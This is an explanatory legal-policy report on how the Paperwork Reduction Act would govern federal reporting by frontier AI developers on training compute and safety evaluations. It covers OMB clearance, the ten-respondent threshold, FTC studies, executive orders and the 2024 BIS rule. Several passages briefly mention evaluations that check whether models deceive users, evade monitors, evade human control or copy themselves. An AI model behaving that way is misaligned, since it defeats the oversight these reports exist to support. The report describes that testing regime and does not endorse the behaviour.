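# The Paperwork Reduction Act and Mandatory Reporting by Frontier AI Developers

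## The Act and the reports asked of AI developers

The Paperwork Reduction Act is a United States statute that controls how federal agencies collect information from people and organizations outside the federal government. Congress passed it in 1980 and rewrote it in 1995. It covers tax returns, visa applications, pollution readings, grant applications and business surveys. Before using any of these, an agency must show that it needs the information, that it isn't needlessly duplicating what it can already reasonably get, and that it has made answering as easy as practicable. A federal agency that ordered AI companies to report on their models might have to show the same things, depending partly on how many companies it asked. The Act applies to identical questions or requirements put to ten or more persons.

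### Why Congress passed the Act, and why it rewrote it

Complaints about federal paperwork began several decades before the Act. *How to fix the Paperwork Reduction Act* (Mechanick, 2025), a study for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, traces them to the New Deal, when new federal programs began to demand figures from individual businesses. By 1938 President Franklin Roosevelt was worried about the number of reports agencies wanted from industry. The Central Statistical Board, which he had set up to coordinate such requests, asked the public for its views and got volumes of angry letters, many from small firms. The Federal Reports Act of 1942 then required agencies to get approval from the Bureau of the Budget before putting identical questions to ten or more people. The threshold of ten still applies.

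The 1942 law satisfied few people, and its critics disagreed about what was wrong with it. Some thought the budget office was too passive. For more than a decade, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare had made states write detailed annual welfare plans without ever submitting the forms for clearance. Others thought the office was too aggressive. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Power Commission failed to complete investigations into the oil and gas industries, and critics blamed the budget office's reviews of their questionnaires. Congress then removed the independent regulators from the office's control. The charge that paperwork control hinders regulators of powerful industries is thus about fifty years old, though Mechanick notes that the Federal Trade Commission said the change made no significant difference to its investigations.

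Congress also created a Commission on Federal Paperwork, which in 1977 put the annual cost of federal paperwork at $100 billion. According to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs report *Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995* (1995), the 1980 Act concentrated control in one White House office and ended several exemptions, including that of the Internal Revenue Service. It also protected people from penalties for ignoring a form that the White House had not approved. In a signing statement that the Cato Institute reprints, President Jimmy Carter called the law a step "to eliminate wasteful and unnecessary Federal paperwork".

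Congress rewrote the Act in 1995 partly because paperwork had kept growing and partly because of a Supreme Court decision, *Dole v. United Steelworkers* (1990). The case concerned rules that made employers warn their workers about dangerous chemicals, and the Court held that the Act did not cover rules requiring one private party to inform another. Congress overturned the decision by widening the definition of a "collection of information" to include requiring disclosure "to third parties or the public". Under that wording, a federal rule requiring AI developers to publish their safety results would be a collection of information, just as a confidential form sent to an agency would be.

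The rewrite also gave the public 60 days to comment on a proposed form before it went to the White House. It set goals of cutting the government-wide burden by at least 10 percent in each of fiscal years 1996 and 1997, then 5 percent in each of the next four.

Reducing paperwork is only part of the Act's purpose. The first purpose listed in the 1995 text is to minimize the burden of paperwork, and the second is to secure the greatest possible public benefit from the information that government collects. The Senate committee described two pictures of government information, one of the dedicated public servant who uses it to uncover problems and enforce laws, and the other of "the faceless bureaucrat" with intrusive questions. It presented the Act as an attempt to manage both.

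### OMB and OIRA

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that succeeded the Bureau of the Budget, administers the Act. It also prepares the president's budget and oversees agency management. The 1980 Act created the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) within OMB to review collections of information. The president appoints OIRA's head, the Administrator, subject to Senate confirmation. President Ronald Reagan soon had OIRA review agencies' regulations as well, which made it a center of political controversy in the 1980s. A rule requiring companies to file reports could therefore undergo two OIRA reviews, one as a regulation and one as a collection of information.

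An agency drafts its questions, estimates how long people will need to answer them, takes public comment and sends the package to OIRA. If OIRA approves, the collection gets a control number, valid for up to three years. Senator William Roth of Delaware, who chaired the Governmental Affairs Committee, told the Senate in 1995 that this process applied with "very few exceptions" to all collections from ten or more persons. The Act has two purposes, which OIRA must also pursue by law: to minimize burden and to maximize the practical utility of what agencies collect.

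### The three tests

The standards are in section 3506(c)(3) of Title 44 of the U.S. Code, which requires an agency to certify ten things about each collection and supply a record that supports the certification. Three of the ten matter most, while several others are routine, such as using plain wording and stating how long records must be kept.

The first is that the collection must be "necessary for the proper performance of the functions of the agency", and the information must have "practical utility". The *Paperwork Reduction Act (PRA) of 1995* defines practical utility as an agency's ability to use information, particularly "the capability to process such information in a timely and ...". The test therefore applies to the agency as much as to the data, and a figure of great scientific interest fails if the agency will leave it unread. A neighboring item on the list also requires the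 office that designed the collection to have planned and set aside resources for using the information it receives.

The collection also must not be "unnecessarily duplicative of information otherwise reasonably accessible to the agency". The words "unnecessarily" and "reasonably" leave room for judgment. Some duplication may be necessary, for instance when an agency wants to check a published number against a sworn one. Information may exist without being reasonably accessible, perhaps because another body holds it under a promise of secrecy. These examples are interpretations of the wording, and the statute does not settle either one.

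The third test is burden, which Congress defined as the "time, effort, or financial resources" that people spend to generate, maintain or provide information. The definition covers reading the instructions, installing systems, searching for data, and completing and sending the form. An agency must reduce that burden "to the extent practicable and appropriate", and the statute lists ways of doing so:

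- setting different requirements or timetables according to the resources of those who must answer
- clarifying, consolidating or simplifying the requirements
- exempting some people from all or part of the collection

The agency makes the certification, but OIRA can disagree and refuse approval. None of the three tests gives an agency the power to demand anything. That power has to come from another statute, and the Act then governs how the agency may use it.

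### Training compute and safety evaluations

Two kinds of information recur in proposals for AI reporting: what goes into a model and what the finished model can do.

A *training run* is the process that produces a model. A large neural network begins with random numbers as its parameters, the internal settings that determine its output. During the run, thousands of specialized chips pass text and other data through the network, measure its errors and adjust the parameters to shrink them, over and over, for weeks or months. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process. For a standard language model a common approximation is

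$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The factor of six arises because each token costs about two operations per parameter to process and about four more to work out the corrections.

US bills and laws often set the threshold for a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general models, at 10^26 operations. By the formula, a model with a trillion parameters reaches that threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. A chip that performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would take nearly 8,000 years to reach it, and 30,000 such chips would take a little over three months.

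This number appeals to regulators because it fits on one line of a form and the developer knows it roughly in advance, having to reserve the chips and electricity. But two companies could count the same work differently unless the form specified what to include. Developers now train models further after the main run, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and learns from its scores. They also abandon runs, restart them and use one model to write training data for another. Compute also doesn't measure danger. More of it has generally produced more capable models, but better methods keep producing more capability from the same number of operations.

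A *safety evaluation* tests the model itself. Some evaluations test for dangerous capabilities by giving the model tasks such as breaking into a copy of a real computer network or solving laboratory problems that would stall someone building a biological weapon. Others look for unsafe behavior, such as deceiving a user or evading a monitor. In *red-teaming*, people or other AI systems try to draw harmful behavior out of the model. Results depend heavily on the set-up. A model may fail a task on its first attempt with no tools but succeed at least once in fifty attempts with a debugger, so a pass rate is hard to interpret unless the testers also describe the tools, the number of attempts and any safeguards they switched off. A useful evaluation report is therefore long, technical and different for each model.

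Developers already publish much of this in a *system card*, a document that describes a new model's capabilities, testing and safeguards. The developer chooses what to include, and the public usually doesn't see the card until the model is released.

### Why a government might want the reports

Early warning is the most obvious reason to require reports. A compute report could alert officials to an unusually large training run months before anyone could use the resulting model, and evaluation results could then show whether the model had crossed a dangerous threshold. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service says that the current voluntary reviews before release may help agencies detect vulnerabilities and routes to abuse sooner, but that gaps remain if major developers decline to take part. A legal duty to report would close that gap, though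 officials might still not understand the reports quickly enough to act on them.

Reports would also let someone other than the developer check its safety claims. A company that sells a model has an interest in describing it as safe, and readers of a system card usually cannot see the tests that the company left out. Under earlier agreements with a federal standards agency, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access to major models, but according to the Congressional Research Service, the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing or cover every frontier company. Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, wanted firmer obligations. Their summary, which Ripon Advance reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), included model cards (similar to system cards), independent audits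 and incident reports, with duties that varied by developer size.

Reports can also help agencies plan. An agency that knew how many large training runs were under way, and on what scale, could better judge the demand for electricity, the need for export controls or the number of testers to hire. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency, gave defense planning as its reason when it proposed in 2024 to require reports on both training and safety tests.

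Collecting the reports takes staff time and also poses a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warned that gathering sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers. A full account of how testers got a model to attack a network could be dangerous if attackers obtained it, though a compute figure on its own would reveal fairly little.

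### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, AI developers have no general federal duty to report training compute or safety evaluations. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register in June, invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider sharing, and disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing. Officials finalized the framework for that access in August, according to CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called it a de facto licensing system. Six companies have since promised the White House that they will hire outside safety auditors by December 31, but these pledges are also voluntary, according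 to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) discusses. In Congress, eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). By December 4, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier bills, each of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

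Compulsory federal reporting would need a legal basis that the executive order does not provide. An analysis at Just Security, a legal forum, argued in June that the administration could not lawfully have imposed mandatory licensing without authority from a statute, and the same reasoning extends to compulsory reporting. If Congress passed a law authorizing such reporting, or an agency found the authority in an existing law, the agency would have to satisfy the three tests before enforcing the requirement, unless the requirement fell outside the Paperwork Reduction Act or Congress waived the Act.

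It is hard to predict from the Act's general record whether its three tests would discipline mandatory reporting by frontier developers or weaken it. Mechanick credits OIRA's reviews with enormous cuts in unnecessary burden, though only for a small fraction of collections. He also finds that the public comment process is rarely effective and that delays lead agencies to postpone or abandon collections they need. An agency that had to explain in advance how it would use a compute figure might write a more precise question, or it might have to drop the question because it could not yet explain the use. The duplication test might spare developers from repeating what is in their system cards, or it might leave officials dependent on documents that developers wrote about themselves. Few writers have directly addressed how the Act would affect AI reporting, so any answer has to rely on the statute's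 text and on experience with other kinds of forms.

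## Whether the Act covers reports from a handful of companies

An agency must meet the three tests only if it is conducting a collection of information, and frontier AI may have too few companies to supply the ten respondents in that definition. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders among American developers, and lists Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft as other frontier developers. With xAI, which makes the Grok models, that comes to seven. An agency might be able to question all seven without White House approval, depending on the form of the request. Courts and agencies have had little occasion to apply the Act to AI reporting, so answers in particular cases are interpretations of the statute and of OMB's regulation.

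### Seven letters or one rule

The threshold of ten persons is in section 3502(3) of Title 44, and a corporation counts as a person. The Office of Management and Budget (2011) sets the counting rules in its regulation on the Act, 5 CFR 1320.3. The count includes everyone to whom an agency addresses the questions within any 12-month period, and any independent body to which a recipient will probably pass them on, including a separately incorporated subsidiary. It excludes a company's employees and any contractors it hires to help it comply.

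OMB treats some collections as involving ten or more persons without first counting respondents. It deems this true of any reporting, recordkeeping or disclosure requirement in "a rule of general applicability", and presumes it true of questions addressed to "all or a substantial majority of an industry". Lawyers ordinarily take "deemed" as final and "presumed" as open to rebuttal.

Suppose an agency with the power to demand answers writes to Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in March, asking each for the training compute of its largest model. Seven respondents is below the Act's threshold of ten. In September the agency hears of three more companies with very large training runs and sends them the same letter. That makes ten respondents within 12 months, so the Act applies. The agency could also reach ten without writing to anyone else, if three of the original seven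 had to forward the questions to separately incorporated subsidiaries that did the training.

The presumption about industries complicates even the first seven letters. They would reach most frontier developers, so OMB could presume that ten or more persons were involved. The agency's best reply would be to list every company in the industry, because the presumption fails if there are only seven. It might also argue that the relevant industry is AI software in general, where seven companies are a small minority. The regulation doesn't define "industry", and if the agency guessed wrong, companies could ignore its demands without penalty.

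Suppose the agency instead issues a rule that anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must report the figure within 30 days. This is a rule of general applicability because it applies to anyone who trains such a model. The Act therefore covers it even if only two companies ever train one, and even if the question and answers are exactly the same as in the letters. This result comes from OMB's regulation. The statute mentions only the number ten, so a court could conceivably read that threshold more narrowly.

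Letters would let the agency start immediately, without the 60-day comment period or OIRA's review. They could also help it learn what to ask before writing a rule. The Commerce Department surveyed developers in January 2024, months before it proposed one. But a letter binds only the company it names. An unfamiliar developer with a huge training run would not have to report anything until officials noticed it, and finding such developers is one of the main reasons for collecting compute figures.

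The threshold applies to "identical" questions, so an agency could also avoid it by asking each developer different ones. If the differences were real, the letters would fall outside the definition however many the agency sent. This would defeat the purpose of asking about training compute, because officials want figures they can compare. It makes more sense for safety evaluations, because tests differ from model to model and an official who has read one company's system card may have questions that would be pointless to ask another.

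### How the FTC keeps its studies small

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the antitrust and consumer-protection agency, has long experience keeping its information requests to fewer than ten companies. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to file special reports for a study, even when it suspects nobody of breaking the law. The 1980 Act ended the exemption from OMB review that independent regulators had gained in the 1970s, and OMB now lists the FTC among the agencies the Act covers.

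In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to answer questions about partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. The questions covered, among other things, how the companies competed for the inputs that generative AI needs and what they had already told other governments. They had 45 days to respond.

In September 2025 the FTC (2025) sent orders to seven companies whose chatbots can act as companions, including OpenAI and xAI. Meta and its subsidiary Instagram each received one, in line with OMB's practice of counting separately incorporated affiliates individually. The commission asked how the companies "measure, test, and monitor for negative impacts before and after deployment", particularly impacts on children. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025), the standard text, again set a 45-day deadline. These orders are probably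 the closest thing so far to a compulsory federal report on safety evaluations, and they were under the threshold because they had only seven recipients. They were also part of a one-time study of a single kind of harm and did not require the companies to report on their next models.

On October 28, 2026, the FTC (2026) ordered nine airline, ride-sharing and food-delivery companies to provide information about personalized pricing. According to a practitioner's post on LexBlog, a site for legal blogs, such studies almost always have nine or fewer subjects because the Paperwork Reduction Act applies to larger ones.

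A study of large landlords proposed in January 2025 did need more than nine recipients. The outgoing administration's commission voted to begin the process six days before President Trump returned to office. Two Republican commissioners who opposed nearly everything else the commission did that winter voted for it. Ferguson and Holyoak (2025) explained in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the vote was "purely procedural". After 60 days of public comment, the new commission would decide whether to send the orders to OMB, and the new OMB would decide whether to approve them. The Act lets the majority of a multi-member commission vote to overrule a refusal, but that would help little once the majority had changed.

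The commissioners in office can launch a study of nine companies themselves, but adding a tenth gives the White House a say and may leave the final decision to the next administration. Larger studies do get cleared. The FTC's *Agency Information Collection Activities* was the second of two public notices for a study the commission was submitting for OMB clearance, on how well its merger remedies had worked. In the landlord case, Ferguson and Holyoak thought that nine companies were too few for a comprehensive study. In frontier AI, nine companies would include nearly every developer, so an agency loses much less by staying under the threshold.

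### A duty to publish

An agency might prefer to require developers to publish their results instead of reporting them to the agency. Until 1995, the Act would not have covered such a requirement, because of *Dole v. United Steelworkers*. OMB had used the Act to reject parts of the Labor Department's rule on chemical warnings that it considered unnecessary. One of these would have given workers on shared sites, such as construction sites, access to safety data sheets from every employer there. The steelworkers' union and its allies sued, and in 1990 the Supreme Court ruled for them by seven votes to two. The majority reasoned that Congress had written the 1980 Act to cover information that agencies gather for their own use, not information that companies give directly to workers, such as a label on a chemical drum.

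Congress reversed that result in 1995, and the FTC responded that year with a notice asking OMB to clear disclosure provisions in the FTC's existing regulations. The notice also revised the agency's burden estimates to include what companies spent on informing consumers.

Under the Office of Management and Budget regulation, if a requirement to compile information would be a collection when the company sent the result to an agency, it is also a collection when the company must publish the result. A federal rule requiring every developer above 10^26 operations to post a system card therefore needs approval. So does a rule requiring developers to keep logs of their safety tests, even if no official ever asks to see them. The Act does not cover the system cards that companies publish now, since no federal agency requires them, or disclosures required by California or New York law.

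OMB makes an exception for information that the federal government originally supplied to a company for release to the public. A rule that developers display a warning in the government's own words would qualify. The exception might also apply if federal testers evaluated a model, wrote up the results and had the developer post that text unchanged. The exception would be hard to apply to a card in which the developer describes its own tests.

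An agency couldn't avoid the Act's requirements by asking only for a signed statement that the developer had tested its model. OMB's definition of information generally excludes certifications, but only if they impose no burden beyond identifying the signer, the date and the document. A certification that replaces evidence of compliance with a regulation would probably count as a collection of information.

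The steelworkers had objected to a budget office weakening safety warnings for workers, and since 1995 that office has had the same power over warnings for the public. OIRA could refuse to approve part of a system-card rule because it thought readers wouldn't use the information. But the agency writing the rule would first have to publish its proposed requirements for comment, so outside researchers could point out omissions, such as the number of attempts behind a pass rate.

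### Voluntary requests

An agency can't avoid the Act by making reporting voluntary. OMB's definition of a collection of information covers "any requirement or request", whether an answer is mandatory, voluntary or a condition of some benefit. The forms it lists include contracts, agreements and oral communications.

This affects the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), CAISI announced agreements on May 5, 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. These five companies are too few to trigger the Act, unless CAISI's requests fall under the presumption about industries. If CAISI asked ten companies in a year for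 the same written test results, it would need approval, even if every company had signed voluntarily.

The executive order of June 2, 2026 created a second voluntary channel, which gives the government 30-day early access to models. Under the Federal Register text, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to design the framework with developers. A developer can also use the framework to ask whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model" and to work with officials to choose the trusted partners that will get the model early. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, based on a classified benchmarking process that measures cyber capabilities.

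Officials arranged to brief companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta on the finished framework, Semafor reported. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that Nvidia staff also attended the meetings on August 4 and that only participating companies would get the details. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) added that the framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download. Excluding open models probably helps keep the number of participants below ten, but it misses developers such as those of the Chinese models Kimi K3 and Qwen.

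It's hard to see how officials could have built this framework through the Act's ordinary procedure. The first public comment period alone would have taken all 60 days they had, and to open it they would have had to tell the public what they planned to ask. The order requires officials to carry it out "consistent with applicable law", so it doesn't excuse them from the Act if the framework includes a standard questionnaire for ten or more developers. Conner noted that the framework was still secret in October, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered, let alone count the recipients or compare the questions.

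Critics doubt that the framework is voluntary. The Center for American Progress points out that on June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and forced them out of public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. This dispute does not affect whether the Act applies, because identical requests to ten companies are a collection whether the companies answer freely or because they fear losing permission to release a model.

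The order also sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse through which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, and this part is more likely to pass the threshold. If the Treasury gave banks, hospitals and utilities a standard form for reporting flaws that AI had found, the form would soon have more than ten respondents and would need approval unless an exemption applied.

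The safety-audit pledge that six companies gave the White House falls outside the Act. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. On December 3 the chairs of the White House's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four of its goals, including the hiring of auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). An agency that had the auditors gather information for it could still be responsible for a collection, since OMB counts information that an agency causes someone else to obtain, but six companies would be fewer than the ten respondents the Act requires.

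An agency that wants to hear from more companies without seeking approval can publish a general request for comment in the Federal Register. OMB's definition of "information" excludes the replies, provided that commenters don't have to supply particular facts about themselves to get full consideration. Developers could choose how much detail to give about their testing. The agency would learn most from those with the most flattering results, and it couldn't make the others reply.

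### Access to a model

Under both CAISI's agreements and the executive order, the government mainly gets to use a model rather than receive answers to questions. OMB defines information as "any statement or estimate of fact or opinion", in any form. The definition generally excludes samples of products and facts that an agency's employees or agents obtain by direct observation. For example, a government laboratory that crashes a car and measures the damage is observing a product, without any report from the manufacturer.

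Testing a model seems to fit the same exclusion. Federal testers give the model a task and record whether it succeeds. The model's output may contain factual statements, but the testers' finding comes from their own observation. A set of model weights, the file of parameters, fits the exclusion for product samples less neatly, because OMB wrote it with physical objects in mind. OMB may also decide that any particular item is information, even if it would otherwise be excluded.

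The exclusion does not cover the paperwork that usually comes with access. Testers need to know which safeguards are active, which tools the model had in training and what the developer's own red team found. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies in the executive order's framework may face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and red-teaming results. OMB excludes unscripted conversation in connection with direct observation, so a tester could ask an engineer about an odd result. But a standard questionnaire for ten developers would be a collection, even if each developer filled it in while officials were testing its model.

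This difference matters more for reports on training compute than for reports on safety evaluations. Officials with access to a model and skilled staff can evaluate its safety themselves and avoid the Act. They can't measure training compute that way, because using a finished model doesn't reveal how many operations went into training it. Inspectors might estimate the figure by counting chips at a data center, if some other law let them in. Otherwise they need a statement from the developer or its cloud provider, and the Act applies once they ask ten companies for one. The duplication test determines whether the government's own evaluations make a company's evaluation report redundant.

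Access also gives the public much less to examine than a reporting rule would. An agency running its own tests doesn't have to publish its questions or explain how it will use the results. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June 2026 Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the executive order. The Act would have required the government to tell the public what it was asking and why, though it wouldn't necessarily have forced CAISI to publish its findings.

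### Investigations and intelligence

Section 3518(c) exempts some collections from the Act regardless of how many people must answer. The exemptions cover criminal investigations, civil suits in which the United States is a party, and administrative actions or investigations "against specific individuals or entities". The last exemption does not extend to a general investigation of a category, such as a class of licensees or an entire industry, so the Act still applies there.

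In October 2026 the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, first reported the demands and described them as an inquiry into consumer harms, while CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) put them in the context of public concern about frontier models. If the commission is investigating those two companies, it can demand their test records without OMB's approval, and it could add a dozen more companies if it had grounds to investigate each. This exemption for investigations doesn't cover 6(b) studies, because the FTC conducts them without a specific law-enforcement purpose. That helps explain why the commission is careful to limit those studies to nine companies.

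An agency can get far more detail from an investigation than from a form, including internal messages and draft evaluations. But it usually has to wait for something to go wrong, so investigations are a poor way to get early warning of a training run. The agency also learns very little about companies it doesn't suspect, and the answers generally stay confidential unless the case leads to a complaint or a settlement. If officials turned investigations into a standing program by sending every developer the same demand after each new model, the program would be close to the industry-wide inquiry that Congress put back under the Act.

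The exemption for intelligence activities could be much wider in practice. Section 3518(c) uses the definition in Executive Order 12333, the 1981 order that governs American intelligence agencies. That definition covers whatever the order authorizes those agencies to do. The NSA is one of them, and under the June 2026 order its director decides which models the framework covers. If the NSA sent 20 developers a questionnaire as part of authorized intelligence work, the questionnaire would need neither public comment nor a control number.

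It is less clear that reviewing an American company's commercial product before release is intelligence work. The NSA could argue that it is because foreign hackers might use the model. The Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which isn't an intelligence agency, would have a weaker case for sending the same questions without OIRA's review. An administration that wanted to avoid that review when questioning many developers would therefore have a reason to give the job to the NSA. There would then be no public notice from which outside researchers could learn what the government was asking, and no comment period in which a small developer could object that the questions were excessive.

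## The Commerce Department's 2024 reporting proposal

The federal government has tried once to make frontier developers report regularly on both their training runs and their safety tests. President Joe Biden started the effort with Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule to carry out the order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. BIS planned to satisfy the Paperwork Reduction Act with an approval it already held for surveys of defense suppliers, so it never had to publicly justify its AI questions separately under the Act.

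### The order and the first survey

In section 4.2 of the order, Biden told the Commerce Secretary to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The definition, which the Federal Register (2024) printed with the proposed rule, covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that were trained on broad data and worked in many contexts. A model also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. Examples included helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power.

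Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute that lets the president prepare American industry to support the national defense. Section 705 allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including to study what that industry can do. Executive Order 13603, issued in 2012, delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to BIS. Executive Order 14110 therefore told BIS to use a power it already had.

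Critics called the proposal a misuse of an emergency law. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, objected that the government should not use emergency powers in peacetime for purposes not directly related to defense production. In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, an article for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2024) treats this objection as typical and considers it a reasonable policy argument but a weak legal one. Section 705 is broadly worded, Congress has repeatedly widened the definition of "national defense", and presidents of both parties have used the statute for other purposes, such as supplying California with natural gas during the 2000–2001 energy crisis. The developers would probably have had to bring any lawsuit themselves, and none of those that commented on the rule opposed mandatory reporting in principle.

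The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent its first mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024), the White House announced that month that the Commerce Department was already compelling developers to report information, particularly safety test results. The survey, which BIS later called a pilot, asked for much the same information as the proposed rule would have, but only once.

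### What companies would have had to report

Under the rule proposed on September 11, 2024, reporting would be triggered by either a training run of more than 10^26 operations or a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second and networking faster than 300 gigabits a second. Biden's order had set the networking threshold at 100 gigabits a second. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, for which the order set a threshold of 10^23 operations.

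The cluster trigger applied only to very large installations. If each chip has a theoretical maximum of 10^15 operations a second, a cluster needs 100,000 of them to reach 10^20. Running at 40 percent of maximum speed, such a cluster could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about a month. A company with 30,000 of the same chips could complete the run in a little over three months, and would have to report the run but not the cluster.

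A company that met either trigger, or planned to within six months, would have had to email BIS every quarter. Suppose the rule had been in force in 2025 and a company was planning a large run for September. Its April 15 notice would have covered everything planned until October 15, including that run. The company would then have had 30 days to answer detailed questions from BIS, 14 days to correct any answer BIS found incomplete, and seven days to answer any clarifying questions. BIS could have had a fairly full account by early June, three months before training started.

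The schedule would have worked less well for a company that decided on a run shortly before starting it. If the company decided on April 20 to begin a three-month run on May 1, its first notice would have been due on July 15 and its answers to BIS's questions in mid-August, after the run had ended.

Under the proposal, a company with nothing new to report would still have to confirm that every quarter, and could stop only after seven such filings in a row. One large training run could therefore lead to almost two years of further emails, though most would take minutes.

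BIS's questions had to cover these topics:

- current and planned training, including the physical and digital security around it
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, with any steps the company had taken to meet safety objectives
- other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security

The list does not include the amount of training compute. BIS would have learned from a notice that a run exceeded 10^26 operations, but not whether it used twice or twenty times that many. BIS could have asked, because its questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics. The proposed rule counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, and it included later stages, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in training. It was less clear about whether a company had to add the stages together.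 A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations in the main run and 4 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would exceed the threshold if it counted them as one run, but not if it counted them as two.

For red-teaming, BIS was particularly interested in whether a model could help non-state actors obtain biological weapons, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. But the rule only required companies to report tests they had done, so a developer that had never tested its model for biological risks would have had no results to send. The rule also didn't require companies to delay a release until BIS had read their answers. A company could finish testing in late April, release the model in May, and not describe the results to BIS until August.

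The answers would have been confidential, because Section 705 forbids the government from publishing them unless the president determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defense. Outside researchers would have learned nothing from the reports that they couldn't already find in system cards.

### An approval written for supply-chain surveys

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, but the Paperwork Reduction Act would have applied regardless of the number because the proposal was a rule of general applicability. The reports therefore needed a control number. According to the Federal Register notice, BIS intended to use 0694-0119, its existing approval for assessments of the industrial base. It estimated that the reports would add 5,000 hours of work a year across all companies, and thought the approval's overall burden estimate could stay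 the same.

This was a *generic clearance*. OMB approves a type of survey and a total number of responses and hours, and the agency then submits each questionnaire for a shorter review. The total here was 28,000 responses and 308,000 hours a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Defense Industrial Base Assessment*, a supporting statement from 2022, shows how one survey used the approval. BIS wanted to survey about 1,000 organizations in the microelectronics industry, which would each spend an average of 16 hours responding. It subtracted 16,000 hours from the unused 308,000 and published no separate notice for comment, because the generic approval already covered the survey. However, it consulted named experts from government and industry and wrote an eight-page justification specific to microelectronics.

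The supporting statement for the generic approval gives the fullest account of its purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) submitted a new version in 2025, titled *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*. BIS had used nearly the same wording in 2019, so the September 2022 version, which was in force when BIS proposed the AI rule, probably made the same case.

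According to the statement, BIS needs the information to "benchmark industry performance and raise awareness of diminishing manufacturing capabilities". It uses the survey answers to assess an industry's finances, production and competitiveness, usually for a report that takes 12 to 18 months. Most surveys cover jobs, suppliers, sales, research, investment and export controls. The statement does not mention red-teaming, dangerous capabilities or the security of model weights.

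Questions about computing clusters fit this justification reasonably well, since a cluster is a production facility and industrial surveys normally measure capacity. Planned training runs also resemble planned production. However, BIS usually asks for three years of past data and one year of estimates, while the rule would have required a new forecast every quarter.

Red-team results are much harder to fit in. BIS's best argument would be that the statement allows "a few non-standard questions" for a particular industry or the agency that asked for the survey. A generic approval can't describe every industry in advance, and *critical technology* is in its title. BIS also gave reasons specific to AI in its notice for the proposed rule. It said that the military could not rely on a model that behaved unpredictably or that attackers could manipulate, and that officials needed to know about dangerous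 capabilities to decide whether the defense industry required new investment to counter them.

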